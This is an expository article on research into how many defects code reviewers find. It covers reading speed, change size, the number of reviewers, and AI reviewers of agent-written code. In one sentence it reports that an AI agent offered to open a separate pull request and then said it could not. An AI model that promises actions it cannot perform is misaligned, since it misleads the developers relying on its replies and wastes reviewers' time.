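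At Microsoft, authors could reject false positives because they knew the code well enough to recognise them. An agent, or a developer who submits code they can't explain, may instead accept a mistaken comment and change correct code to satisfy it. A program like the one at Microsoft would probably count that comment as useful, because nearby code changed afterwards.

Sometimes no person judges the comment. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) classified developers' responses to comments written by AI reviewers, and one category is for developers who passed the comment back to an agent to deal with. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 open source projects. In 928 of them, an AI tool reviewed code written by an agent, and in 872 of those the tool was reviewing its own code.

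Zhong and colleagues also measured how often a comment led to a related edit that remained in the merged code. When people reviewed other people's code, 47.6 percent of conversations led to such an edit without any exchange with an AI agent, compared with 17.5 percent when people reviewed agents' code. The 17.5 percent leaves out any edit made after the agent replied, which happened in two thirds of the conversations about agents' code, so it does not show that agents ignore reviewers. Among the remaining third, about half led to an edit, much the same as for people's code. The replies took up reviewers' time, and these conversations were 11.8 percent longer on average. In one of them, the agent offered to open a separate pull request and then explained that it could not.

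Reviewers also wrote differently to agents. Questions aimed at understanding made up 31 percent of their opening comments on people's code and 17 percent on agents' code. Comments that told the author what to do, without asking anything or pointing out a weakness, made up 12 percent and 33 percent, respectively. Reviewers learn less from giving an instruction than from asking a question, and an agent may carry out a wrong instruction. The shift would still look like an improvement by the Microsoft measure, because instructions lead to edits more reliably than questions do.

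Authors adopted 56.5 percent of the ready-made code that human reviewers proposed and 16.6 percent of the code that AI reviewers proposed, though nearly all of these proposals were for code submitted by people. Among the human proposals, authors adopted 76 percent of those that passed on knowledge, such as a project convention, and 54 percent of those that addressed defects. The 54 percent figure may understate how often reviewers were right, because an author can accept that a defect exists and fix it in another way.

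*On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 7,416 comments by automated reviewers on agents' pull requests. The comments' relevance, clarity and concision had no meaningful association with whether a project accepted the pull request or how long the decision took. Acceptance depends on much besides the comments, so this is only indirect evidence about whether anyone acted on the good ones.

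A reviewer's expertise probably matters more when the author is an agent, because a human author who knows the project can correct an inexperienced reviewer or explain a choice that looks odd. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* reports that agents' pull requests rejected for poor design often included no explanation of the design. Reviewers then had to work out the reasons, and they could reject a sound solution because they did not see its logic.

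*Reviewing Beyond the Change* partly tests whether reviewing agents' changes takes more knowledge of the rest of the project than reviewing people's, by counting comments that draw on such knowledge. In one, a reviewer told an agent about a more commonly used function in a file the agent had not changed. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5 percent named existing code outside the change, and the real share is probably higher because the method misses many references. Agents' pull requests drew slightly more of these comments than people's did, but the difference was within the range the study had defined in advance as negligible. This is evidence against a large difference in the knowledge needed, but it is not decisive, because many of the agents' pull requests came from the accounts of developers who often worked on the project and could have given the agent that knowledge beforehand.

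Studies of reviewers' experience have mostly measured outcomes other than the quality of comments. Cynthia and colleagues found that when core developers commented on the maintainability of agents' code, they more often proposed a different solution, while less experienced contributors focused on how the code was organised. Core developers were also more likely to make sure that automated checks had passed before accepting a change. Both groups accepted most agents' changes without modification, 74 percent on average. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) included reviewers' experience in models of 1.02 million pull requests, but they used those models to explain speed and warning signs such as very large changes.

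None of these researchers tested whether comments on agents' changes are more useful when the reviewer already knows the file. Repeating the Microsoft study on agents' changes would require a different judge, such as a developer who knows the code but had no part in the change, because an agent's edit in response to a comment does not show that the comment was right.

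## Measured detection rates, and the effect of change size and reading speed

To count the bugs that reviewers missed, researchers need to know how many defects the code contained before review. Some have counted the errors found later, in testing and use, and others have planted faults themselves. They report detection rates from about 42 percent, for programmers reading their own code quickly, to 82 percent, for a formal inspection. None of these rates comes from ordinary review, in which a colleague reads a small change in a tool such as CodeFlow or Critique.

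### Fagan's 82 percent

Fagan's "error detection efficiency" is a detection rate. His highest figure, 82 percent, comes from a COBOL program of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote for the insurance company Aetna in 1975. Teams of three to five people inspected the design and then the code, and found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing and preparation for the acceptance test exposed another 8 per thousand. The acceptance test and the first six months of use exposed none, so the inspections found 38 of every 46 known errors.

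The total leaves out any error that testing and six months of use did not expose, so rates calculated this way tend to be too high. If the program had held another 8 errors per thousand statements in parts that Aetna rarely ran, the true rate would have been 38 out of 54, or 70 percent. Fagan also described a case in systems programming, where inspections of design and code together found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. He warned that IBM's results depended on many factors and did not represent every situation.

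Modern reviewers should expect lower detection rates than Fagan's teams, partly because they read code at a later stage. Fagan's teams inspected code as soon as it compiled cleanly, before anyone had tested it, so it still contained mistakes that a simple test would have exposed. At Google, automatic checks run before review, and the remaining defects are probably harder to find. In a later experiment on programs that were already reliable, participants found more errors with Fagan's method than with either of two others, but they found no more than half of the known errors with any method.

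The inspectors at Aetna also had two chances to catch a mistake, once in the design and once in the code. About half of the errors they found were logic errors, and most of those were omissions. An omission is easier to notice when a team compares the code with a design it has already inspected. A reviewer who sees only a diff has to think of the missing case without that help.

The way inspectors counted errors may have raised the figure too. IBM's forms had categories for maintainability and code comments, and the seven errors in Fagan's sample list included an introductory remark that needed expanding and a redundant check. Testing can't expose problems like these, so counting them raises the inspectors' share of the errors found.

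Finally, the inspections took far more effort than a modern review. The teams at Aetna covered 539 statements an hour in their code meetings, so the code alone took about eight hours of meetings with three to five people, each of whom had also prepared.

Code can pass both light review and testing and still contain serious faults. *An Industrial Experience Report on Retro-inspection* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a global technology company that replaced Fagan's method with light review and was disappointed with the results. The company now has experts from outside a division inspect some of that division's code after colleagues have reviewed it and testing is complete. The researchers analysed 3,292 comments from seven rounds of these inspections between 2019 and 2021, in which the inspectors had found logic faults and security vulnerabilities that both earlier checks missed.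 The study doesn't give a detection rate, because the researchers did not count what the first reviewers had caught, and the company often chose projects that were already causing problems.

### Planted faults and security flaws

Seeded-defect experiments suit security research especially well. A vulnerability may cause no visible failure until someone attacks it, so later bug reports are a poor guide to how many vulnerabilities a program contained.

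Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, asked developers to find vulnerabilities that the researchers had injected into Anchor CMS, a web application for publishing content. Unlike in everyday review, the developers were searching an application rather than a colleague's change, and they knew it contained vulnerabilities. A research paper republished by HackerNoon discusses the experiment alongside studies of real review comments, and reports that developers can identify some security problems in review, such as cross-site scripting (a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in other people's browsers), but that review is not very effective at finding them overall.

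Reviewers' detection rates depend heavily on the kind of flaw. In an online experiment, 146 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed code that did not properly check its input. They found the flaw much more easily when the code made a familiar attack visible. For example, if an online shop copies whatever a customer types into its search box straight into a database command, many developers will recognise the flaw because they have seen that attack described. If the shop's quantity box accepts minus three, a customer may be able to get a refund by placing an order, but nothing in the code looks like a known attack. Many participants could not find this less familiar kind of flaw even after the researchers prompted them.

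A single detection rate for "security flaws" would therefore be misleading, because it would depend on which flaws the researchers planted. The same is true of functional defects in general. A researcher who plants obvious faults will measure a high rate, and the experiment can't show whether those faults resemble the ones programmers make.

### Programmers who reviewed their own code

The most detailed figures on reading speed come from the Personal Software Process, a training course in which programmers write about ten small programs and record their time and defects. From the seventh program onwards, they review their own design and code before compiling. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, used these records to calculate the share of known defects that each review removed. Known defects included those found later, during compiling and testing.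 Paulk left out programs with no known defects, since a detection rate can't be calculated for them.

Advice based on Fagan's work is to prepare for a code inspection at about 100 lines an hour and never faster than 200. Paulk compared reviews that exceeded that limit with those that didn't. In 613 reviews of C programs, programmers who read faster than the limit found 42 percent of the known defects on average, and those who kept to it found 52 percent. In 330 reviews of C++ programs, the figures were 44 and 53 percent. Excluding outliers changed these averages by less than two percentage points.

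Averages like these are poor predictors of how any one review will go. Whether a programmer kept to the limit accounted for only 2 to 3 percent of the variation in detection rates. For the C programs, reviewers most often found either none of the defects or all of them, probably because a small program often contains only one or two.

Paulk also estimated the effect of speed without dividing reviews at a fixed limit. Each extra hour spent per thousand lines was associated with a detection rate two to four percentage points higher, so slowing from 200 lines an hour to 100 would add 10 to 20 points. The rate didn't jump at any particular speed. The limit of 200 came from advice on inspections, and slower reading was better both above and below it. Researchers still use it as a boundary. For example, in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and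 colleagues (2020) counted every review faster than 200 lines an hour as rushed.

Careful people may both read slowly and find more defects, so Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, allowed for each developer's ability and other features of how the person worked. Using two sets of course data, covering 371 and 246 programs, they found that reading speed still mattered. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two thirds of those in designs. This supports Paulk's earlier result but is not an independent check on it, since both studies used records from the same kind of course.

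These rates also don't apply directly to review by a colleague. Programmers who read their own code know what they meant it to do, which helps them notice slips but not mistaken ideas. The programmers also reviewed their code before compiling it, so the totals include mistakes that the compiler would have reported.

Paulk also had data from two professional projects, with conflicting results on reading speed. In a pilot project in which five programmers built 15 modules, slower reading went with a higher detection rate when the programmers reviewed their own designs and code and when the team inspected the designs. The effect was not statistically significant in the team's code inspections. The other project, which maintained a high-reliability system, supplied 162 code inspections. Teams that exceeded the recommended meeting speed of 250 lines an hour found 72 percent of the known defects,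 while those that kept to it found 61 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Paulk suggests that the project had so many other quality controls that a lapse in one hardly mattered. Another possibility is that the teams slowed down for difficult code, where they were also likely to miss more.

| Data | Code | Share of known defects found | Where the total came from |
|---|---|---|---|
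| Fagan, Aetna | one new program, design and code | 82% | inspection, testing and six months of use |
| Fagan, systems programming | design and code | about two thirds | errors reported during development |
| Paulk, course programs | the programmer's own code | 42–44% when fast, 52–55% when slow | review, compiling and testing |
| Paulk, high-reliability project | a colleague's code, read by a team | 72% when fast, 61% when slow | defects found by the inspection or known later |

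In another classroom, how students kept records seems to have mattered more than any of this. *Peer review spreadsheet* (2013), a teacher's blog post, reports that the share of defects a class found through peer review rose from about 10 percent to about 50 percent in the first semester of logging reviews in a spreadsheet, and stayed there. The teacher does not claim academic rigour. The spreadsheet may have made students review more carefully, but it may also have led them to record defects they would previously have just fixed.

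### The limits from Cisco

Smart Bear, which sold a review tool called Code Collaborator, published limits on the size of a review as well as its speed, based on a study at the network equipment maker Cisco that ended in May 2006. Jason Cohen, Smart Bear's founder, told Dr. Dobb's that 50 developers had carried out 2,500 reviews of production code over ten months, using his company's tool and holding no meetings. The company's summary on AgileConnection, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, recommends reviewing no more than 200 lines at a time, with an absolute maximum of 400. It advises against reading faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and says that a reviewer reading more than 1,000 is probably not looking at the code at all. It recommends sessions of no more than 60 minutes, or 90 at most.

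Cisco's developers did not work this way. The 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines per review, though a few very large changes may account for much of the total.

Smart Bear measured defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines, and treated it as a measure of how effective the reviewers were. It never estimated how many defects the code contained. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* (Conley, 2009), a blog post about Cohen's chapter on the study, explains how the company counted defects. The tool's own defect records were not reliable enough, so the researchers picked 300 reviews at random and read the discussions. They counted as a defect any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, including a renamed variable. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines, and 61 percent of reviews found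 none. This average is not directly comparable with the 38 at Aetna, because Fagan's teams were looking for errors that made a program malfunction or depart from its specification.

Density can rank reviews in the wrong order. Suppose a reviewer at the online shop finds one of the two defects in a 20-line change, and another reviewer finds all ten defects in a 400-line change. The first review has a detection rate of 50 percent and a density of 50 defects per thousand lines. The second has a detection rate of 100 percent but a density of 25, so Smart Bear's measure would rate it half as effective. Very small changes also produce extreme densities, since a single defect found in ten lines counts as 100 per thousand. This could explain part of the high density that Smart Bear saw in reviews of fewer than 200 lines.

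The speed limit has a similar problem. According to Conley, Cohen's chapter also reports that reviewers found defects at a roughly constant rate per hour, whatever the size of the change, and AgileConnection puts this at about 15 an hour. If that is so, density follows from speed by division:

defects per thousand lines = 15 ÷ (thousands of lines read per hour).

The formula gives a defect density of 75 at 200 lines an hour, 30 at 500, and 15 at 1,000. Density falls smoothly, with no speed at which reviewers suddenly begin to miss things, and drops below the study's average of 32 at about 470 lines an hour. Cohen's chapter reports below-average density in 87 percent of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour, roughly as the formula predicts. The 450-line figure reflects where the curve crosses the average, so it doesn't show how fast a person can read code and still understand it.

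The constant rate is evidence that time matters, since a reviewer who spends twice as long finds about twice as many things to change, though this can't continue forever because the code will run out of defects. Conley was surprised that the rate was so steady and would have expected it to depend on the quality of the code and the reviewer's experience.

Smart Bear sold the tool, so it had an interest in the results. This matters less for its advice to review small changes slowly, which does not obviously help sell software, than for its claim that reviewers using the tool found defects seven times as fast as people in four earlier studies of traditional reviews. Smart Bear admitted that it had no control group, because nobody had inspected the same Cisco code by a traditional method.

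In about 15 percent of the study's reviews, the author had added notes to the change to guide the reviewer. Defect density in those reviews was surprisingly low. It never exceeded 30 and was most often zero. The authors may have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the reviewers may have checked only what the notes said. After reading a sample of these reviews, Smart Bear decided on the first explanation, because reviewers often disputed the notes or asked about other lines. Conley leaned towards the second, and wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in the lines that authors had annotated. Without a count of the defects left in the code after review, neither explanation can be ruled out.

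### How long careful reading takes

Sadowski and colleagues found that the median change at Google was 24 lines, which takes about 7 minutes to read at 200 lines an hour. At the same speed, a 600-line change takes 3 hours, or at least two sittings under Smart Bear's 90-minute limit. The table also includes the speed Fagan suggested for meetings about systems code, 150 lines an hour, and the speed above which most reviews at Cisco fell below the average defect density.

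| Change | 150 lines an hour | 200 lines an hour | 450 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 lines | 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 200 lines | 1 hour 20 minutes | 1 hour | 27 minutes |
| 600 lines | 4 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour 20 minutes |

Suppose the 600-line change contains 12 defects. At the rates Paulk found for C programs, a reviewer who kept to 200 lines an hour would find about six of them, and a faster reviewer about five. The slower reviewer might spend well over an hour more to find one more defect. That time would be well spent if the defect would have lost the shop's customers money, but probably not if it was a misspelt message.

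Splitting the 600 lines into 25 changes of 24 lines leaves the same three hours of reading, so reading speed alone doesn't justify small changes. If small changes do get better reviews, the reason must be something else. Reviewers may tire less or understand each change's purpose more easily. Splitting can also hide a defect, because a reviewer who sees the new rounding code on Monday and the refund code on Thursday may not connect them.

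In Paulk's course data, program size had no significant effect on the share of defects reviewers found, once the model controlled for reading speed, coding time and ability. Those programs were small, so the result doesn't show that a 600-line change is as easy to review as a 24-line one. But it suggests that part of the apparent effect of size comes from people reading large changes faster.

None of these studies randomly assigned reviewers to read quickly or slowly, or to review the same work in large or small pieces, so other factors could explain some of the differences they found. Large changes are often of a different kind from small ones, such as a renaming repeated across fifty files, which contains few defects per line and which a sensible reviewer skims. Difficult code slows readers down and probably contains more defects, so slow reviews would find more defects per line even if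 reading slowly didn't help. Its defects may also be harder to find, which would make slow readers look worse when researchers measure the share of defects found. Deadline pressure could make both the author careless and the reviewer hasty. Kemerer and Paulk accounted for differences in ability, but not for all of these factors.

Fagan's results are a reason not to treat any reading speed as a law. At Aetna, the inspectors prepared for code meetings at 709 statements an hour and held them at 539, well above every limit that Paulk tested, but they reported the highest detection rate of all. Fagan remarked that inspections there went four to six times as fast as in systems programming. Code for an insurer's records may have been easier to read than an operating system, and several people were reading it.

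### When an agent wrote the change

The studies of agents' pull requests described so far counted comments, edits and acceptances, none of which can give a detection rate. These counts are closest to the broad count at Cisco, where 61 percent of reviews led to no change in the code. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, the shares of agents' and people's pull requests that needed no revision were only slightly lower, but such counts can't separate sound changes from those whose faults everyone missed.

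Some of the older detection rates don't apply when an agent writes the code. Paulk's reviewers were checking programs they had recently written themselves. A developer who asks an agent for a change and then reads the result is reading code they didn't write, and may not know why it was written that way. That first reading is more like a colleague's review than a self-review, and the course data don't measure how many defects it would catch.

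If Smart Bear was right, the notes that authors wrote at Cisco helped because writing them made authors go through their own code again. When an agent writes the description of its own change, the developer who submits it may skip that step. The description would still steer the reviewer's attention.

Reading speed limits how much code a person can review, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Someone who reviewed 200 lines an hour for a full eight-hour day would get through 1,600 lines, which is 66 changes of the median size at Google but fewer than three changes of 600 lines. Reviewers who receive more than that have to read faster, read selectively or let the queue grow. If the relation in Paulk's data holds for agents' code, reading faster will lower the share of defects that reviewers find, even if agents make no more mistakes per line than people do.

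The faults in agents' changes may also differ from those in the older experiments. Some agents in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* broke a project's conventions or overlooked an existing function. Code with these faults may work perfectly and be wrong only in relation to the rest of the project, so a planted vulnerability is a poor substitute for them. Functional defects in agents' code may be more like those in the older experiments, but the comment counts by Cynthia and colleagues don't show whether the typical defect was a wrong condition or a missing case, like most of the logic errors at Aetna. A researcher can easily plant a wrong condition by altering a line, but a missing case leaves no faulty line for the reviewer to notice. An experiment made up of altered lines could therefore overstate how well people review agents' code.

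A better test would use real mistakes, as Lu and colleagues did to test their AI reviewer. Researchers could mix agents' changes that later failed with sound ones and give them to human reviewers without saying which are which. This would measure detection only for bugs that are eventually discovered, but researchers wouldn't have to guess what an agent's mistakes look like.

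## Experiments and project data on adding more reviewers

Paulk's programmers missed nearly half of the known defects in their own code even when they read slowly. An obvious remedy is to have more people look. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, about open source development, Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Meneely's *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011) also quotes a longer version, in which enough testers and fellow developers will soon find almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to somebody.

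Applied to code review, Linus's law predicts that the share of defects found approaches 100 percent as a project adds reviewers. Raymond was also thinking of people who run the software, so evidence against this prediction would not refute the whole law.

### What a second reviewer should add

A reviewer who finds each defect with probability p misses it with probability 1 − p. If n reviewers work independently, so that one person's miss doesn't make another's more likely, the probability that they all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

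detection rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each reviewer independently finds half of the defects, one finds 50 percent, two find 75 percent and four find 94 percent. As more reviewers are added, the share found approaches 100 percent, as Raymond's slogan implies.

Now suppose that no reviewer can find 30 percent of the defects. The refund error at the online shop would be one of these if none of the reviewers knew how refunds work. If one reviewer still finds 50 percent of all defects, they must find 5 out of every 7 that can be found. Two reviewers then find 0.7 × (1 − (2/7)²), or about 64 percent of all defects, and four find about 70 percent, as would a hundred.

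This can happen even when every defect has some chance of being found. If each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of finding each of the easy half of the defects and a 10 percent chance of finding each of the hard half, one reviewer again finds 50 percent on average. But two find only 59 percent and four find 67 percent, because the extra reviewers mostly find the same easy defects.

| Reviewers | Independent, 50% each | 30% of defects invisible to all | Half easy (90%), half hard (10%) |
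|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 64% | 59% |
| 4 | 94% | 70% | 67% |

The maximum share of defects that reviewers can find therefore depends more on what they have in common than on how many there are. Suppose a specialist finds only the 30 percent of defects that everyone else misses. The specialist looks like a poor reviewer alone, but the specialist and one ordinary reviewer together find 80 percent of the defects, more than four ordinary reviewers do.

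### An experiment with one, two and four reviewers

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, varied the number of reviewers on a live project at Lucent to build a compiler for telephone-switch software. For each of 88 pieces of code, averaging about 300 lines, the researchers randomly chose a team size of one, two or four reviewers besides the author, then drew the members at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some pieces went to two separate teams. The experiment produced 130 meetings, and Siy and Votta classed most of the findings from them as maintainability issues. To compare team sizes, the researchers counted only faults that broke the requirements or design or made the program inefficient.

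The experiment compared defects found per thousand lines. Random assignment makes that measure fairer here than in the Cisco study, because difficult code was as likely to go to one reviewer as to four.

Teams of two found more defects than single reviewers, who did so badly that the researchers stopped using them partway through. Teams of four found no more defects than teams of two, and two pairs working separately did no better than one team of four. The larger teams took significantly more working hours, though not more calendar time. An earlier, uncontrolled study by Buck at IBM had also found no difference between teams of three, four and five.

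The Lucent data don't fit well with an explanation based on shared blind spots. If two reviewers each independently find a share p of the defects, their overlap, meaning the proportion of their combined finds that both made, is p ÷ (2 − p). That is 33 percent when p is 0.5 and 11 percent when p is 0.2. In the example with invisible defects, the overlap rises to 56 percent because both reviewers keep finding the same visible ones. At Lucent the median overlap was zero. An inspection typically found only three or four real defects, so the overlap in any one inspection is a crude measure, but reviewers who shared most of their finds would rarely have had no overlap.

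Reviewers in teams of four also found about as many defects each, while preparing alone, as reviewers in teams of two. Since different reviewers found mostly different defects, the teams of four should have collected nearly twice as many. Porter and colleagues suggest that the larger teams lost their advantage in the meeting. They discarded more of the issues that members brought, possibly including real defects, and their discussions produced no more new finds than those of the smaller teams. Modern code review has no such meeting, so a third or fourth reviewer may add more in a tool like Critique than at Lucent.

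The samples were also small, with seven single-team inspections by one reviewer, 26 by two and 13 by four. A follow-up by Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, reports a large amount of variation in results that the structure of the inspections, including team size, could not explain. According to Rigby and Bird, the reviewers' expertise and the code itself accounted for much more of the variation than the structure did. A manager at Lucent would probably have gained more by choosing two well-suited reviewers than by adding two more.

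### Why agreement between reviewers can mislead

The overlap between reviewers' findings can also be used to estimate how many defects remain. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. If one reviewer finds 6 defects, another finds 5, and 3 are the same, the estimate is 6 × 5 ÷ 3, or 10 defects in total, of which the reviewers have found 8. Porter and colleagues considered the method but rejected it because their reviewers often found entirely different defects, and the formula doesn't work when there is no overlap.

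Invisible defects cause a worse problem. Suppose there are 100 defects, 30 of them invisible, and two reviewers each find 50. On average they have 35.7 in common, so the estimate is 50 × 50 ÷ 35.7, or 70. That is the correct number of visible defects, but it leaves out the other 30. Two reviewers who agree closely may have found nearly everything, or they may have missed the same defects.

### Two reviewers at Microsoft, one at Google

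Rigby and Bird found that developers at Microsoft typically invited three or four people to review a change, and two took part. When more than two took part, the number of comments rose only slightly and the number of revised versions did not increase. Rigby and Bird presented this as new evidence for the rule that two reviewers are enough.

Comments are only a rough measure of defects, and the changes with many reviewers were not typical. Authors and reviewers at Microsoft often invited more people after a first round because the change looked risky or someone else knew the code better. Such changes should attract more comments whoever reviews them, so the small increase is more surprising. The later reviewers may have mostly confirmed what others had written, or they may have answered one narrow question, which could be valuable without adding much text.

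At Google, by contrast, Sadowski and colleagues found that fewer than 25 percent of changes had more than one reviewer, and that even very large changes averaged fewer than two. They also found that changes with more reviewers received more comments on average, unlike at Microsoft. Change size could explain much of this, since larger changes had both more reviewers and more comments, up to an average of 12.5 comments for changes of about 1,250 lines.

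One reviewer is often enough at Google partly because of its approval rules. A change needs approval from someone who owns that part of the code and from someone qualified to judge whether it follows the conventions of its programming language. The change's author often meets one or both requirements. A company without such rules might need a second reviewer to bring the same knowledge to the review.

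The best number of reviewers also depends on how much harm a missed defect would do. Suppose one in ten changes of Google's median size, 24 lines, contains a functional defect, and a second reviewer raises the detection rate from 50 to 64 percent. The second reviewer then catches one extra defect in about every 70 changes. At seven minutes a change, reading those 70 changes takes about eight hours. A team might find that worthwhile for code that handles refunds, but not for code that positions a logo.

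Even in open source projects, where Linus's law seems most applicable because anyone may read the code, the group of reviewers can be small. *Open source software peer review practices*, a case study of the Apache web server, found that the reviewers were "a potentially large, but actually small, group of self-selected experts". This doesn't show that extra reviewers would be useless, but the number of people who could review the code is a poor guide to how many do.

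### Vulnerabilities in code that many people touch

Security is a hard test for Linus's law, because recognising a vulnerability often takes special knowledge. Meneely and Williams (2009) compared the law with the opposite worry, that too many developers make code worse, in the kernel of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They used the project's history to measure how developers had worked together on each file, then compared those measures with known vulnerabilities. Meneely's later dissertation covers the Linux kernel, the programming language PHP and the network analyser Wireshark. Between 3 and 6 percent of their files had a vulnerability reported after release, and files that six or more developers had changed were more likely to have one.

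But those developers were writing the code, and a file with many authors may be inconsistent even if others review it well. *An Empirical Investigation of Socio-technical Code Review Metrics and Security Vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Rodriguez Tejeda and colleagues, 2014) counted reviewers instead, using 159,254 reviews and 667 vulnerabilities that had got past review in Chromium, the open source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size.

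This is more likely to be because risky code attracts reviewers than because reviewers make code less safe. At the shop, the payment code will have more reviewers than the page of opening hours, and attackers will also try harder to break it. A file that changes every week also accumulates reviewers over the years, and each change is another chance to introduce a vulnerability. Accounting for size removes neither problem. Krutauz and colleagues also found that, in Chrome and the software toolkit Qt, the parts of the program with more reviewers tended to have had more earlier defects.

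Meneely and colleagues also found that files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in reviews of earlier vulnerability fixes. Reviewers being drawn to risky code can't easily explain this result, since people with security experience would presumably be drawn to it too. The result fits the example of the specialist, who helps by finding problems the other reviewers can't see.

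General experience may not help in the same way. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares reviews in Chromium OS that caught a vulnerability with reviews that missed one. Every change contained a vulnerability, so the differences can't be due to some changes having none to find. Reviewers were more likely to miss the vulnerability when the change touched more files or directories and, to the researchers' surprise, when the developer had more reviewing experience. This may be because projects send experienced reviewers the hardest changes, or so many changes that they read each one quickly. Vulnerabilities were easier to catch in bug fixes than in other changes, perhaps because a reviewer of a fix is already thinking about what can go wrong.

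### Asking a group and naming a person

The detection formula counts the people who read a change, but a request sent to a group may get fewer readers than recipients. Psychologists call this the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to act, or slower to act, when a group is responsible than when one person is. At Meta, an author can send a change to a whole team. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) suspected in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* that each member would assume somebody else would review it.

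Rigby and colleagues tested the effect of naming an individual reviewer with 12,500 code authors, split evenly at random. For half of them, review requests that went only to a team continued as before. For the other half, the system also named one person, chosen at random from the three reviewers that Meta's recommendation tool ranked highest. This cut the time that changes spent in review by 11.6 percent, and reviewers spent no less time looking at each change. One developer worried that the named reviewers would neglect other work, but the researchers found no slowdown in changes that already had an individual reviewer.

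The trial is strong evidence about speed because it assigned authors to groups at random, but it did not measure how many defects the reviewers found. The same effect could lower detection if reviewers read less carefully because others are also reviewing. If a reviewer who would find 50 percent of the defects alone finds only 30 percent when sharing the job, two such reviewers together find 51 percent, about the same as one working alone.

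### AI reviewers of code by AI agents

Adding AI reviewers costs little, so a project could have ten of them read every change. The extra reviewers would find fewer new defects if they missed the same ones as each other, the model that wrote the code, or human reviewers. Counts of comments, edits and acceptances can't be used to measure this overlap. Shared errors seem most likely when a tool reviews its own work, as in nearly all the AI reviews of agents' code that Zhong and colleagues examined.

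Suppose an agent's changes contain 100 defects, and the model behind the agent can't recognise 50 of them. One review by the same model finds 40. A second, independent review by that model brings the total to 48, and further reviews bring it closer to 50 but never above. If the second reviewer were instead a person who finds half of all defects, whatever their kind, the total would rise from 40 to 70. The gain would be smaller if the person tends to miss the same defects as the model, for instance because both rely on a task description that doesn't mention refunds.

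It is unknown how many errors a model misses when it reviews its own code. A model that misinterpreted the task when writing the code may misinterpret it again when reviewing. It may also catch a slip on a fresh reading, as a programmer does when checking the previous day's work. A model from another company could miss different errors, though both companies may have trained their models on much of the same public code.

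The test by Lu and colleagues at Kuaishou gives a hint about whether AI and human reviewers catch the same bugs, because it used changes that had caused real failures. If people had reviewed those changes before release, the AI reviewer caught bugs they had missed. The results don't show how many of the bugs that people catch the AI reviewer would miss.

Researchers could measure the overlap directly by giving agents' changes with known defects to the model that wrote them, a different model and a person, and recording which defects each one finds. If their findings were statistically independent, a person who finds 50 percent of the defects and a model that finds 40 percent would have 20 percent in common. A much larger overlap would mean that the second reviewer adds less than the formula predicts. Because the defects are known, researchers could also count those that all three reviewers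 missed, which capture-recapture can't do.

Until someone does this, a project that requires two approvals and lets Copilot supply one can't assume it has the protection of two reviewers. Copilot's approval may also make the bystander effect worse, if the human reviewer believes someone has already read the change. Meta's trial did not test that, because the reviewers it named were people.

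## Experiments on attention: mental load, reading order and anchoring

The formula for combining reviewers gives each person a fixed chance of finding a defect, but that chance also depends on conditions such as the size of the change, the position of the defect within it and any comments the reviewer has already read. Researchers have varied these conditions in experiments, mostly online and with planted defects.

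### Keeping several parts of a change in mind

Researchers call a defect delocalised if a reviewer can see it only by comparing separate pieces of code. The refund error at the online shop is delocalised if the rounding code and the refund code are in different files, because neither looks wrong on its own. To notice the error, a reviewer has to keep one piece in working memory while reading the other, and working memory can hold only a few items at a time.

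Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, tested whether reviewers with more working memory find more defects. In 2017, 50 people, 46 of them professional developers, reviewed three changes to the text editor jEdit. The reviewers saw 31 lines of code for one change, 233 for another and 490 for the third. The changes contained 22 defects, most of them planted, and 6 were delocalised. Afterwards, 45 of the participants took a memory test that required remembering letters while doing sums.

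People with better memories found somewhat more of the delocalised defects (rank correlation 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). For the other defects, the correlation was almost exactly zero. Time spent reviewing predicted the results better than memory did, even for delocalised defects, and the researchers concluded that people with average memories can still review well.

The size of the change mattered more. Reviewers found 59 percent of the defects in the small change and 35 percent in the large ones. For a fairer comparison, Baum and colleagues also looked at one type of defect, a function call that passes two values in the wrong order. Reviewers found it 76 percent of the time in the small change and between 32 and 40 percent of the time in the 490-line one. This is better evidence against large changes than the Cisco figures, because the researchers knew how many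 defects the changes contained.

The experiment still doesn't show why size matters. If overload were the cause, the large changes should have hurt reviewers with weaker memories more, but the difference was not significant. Reviewers may have missed more on the large changes because they read faster. Dividing the lines shown by the average time gives about 220 lines an hour for the small change and 520 and 1,230 for the large ones. Order could also have contributed, since everyone reviewed the small change first, though the gap was about the same whether the 490-line change came second or third.

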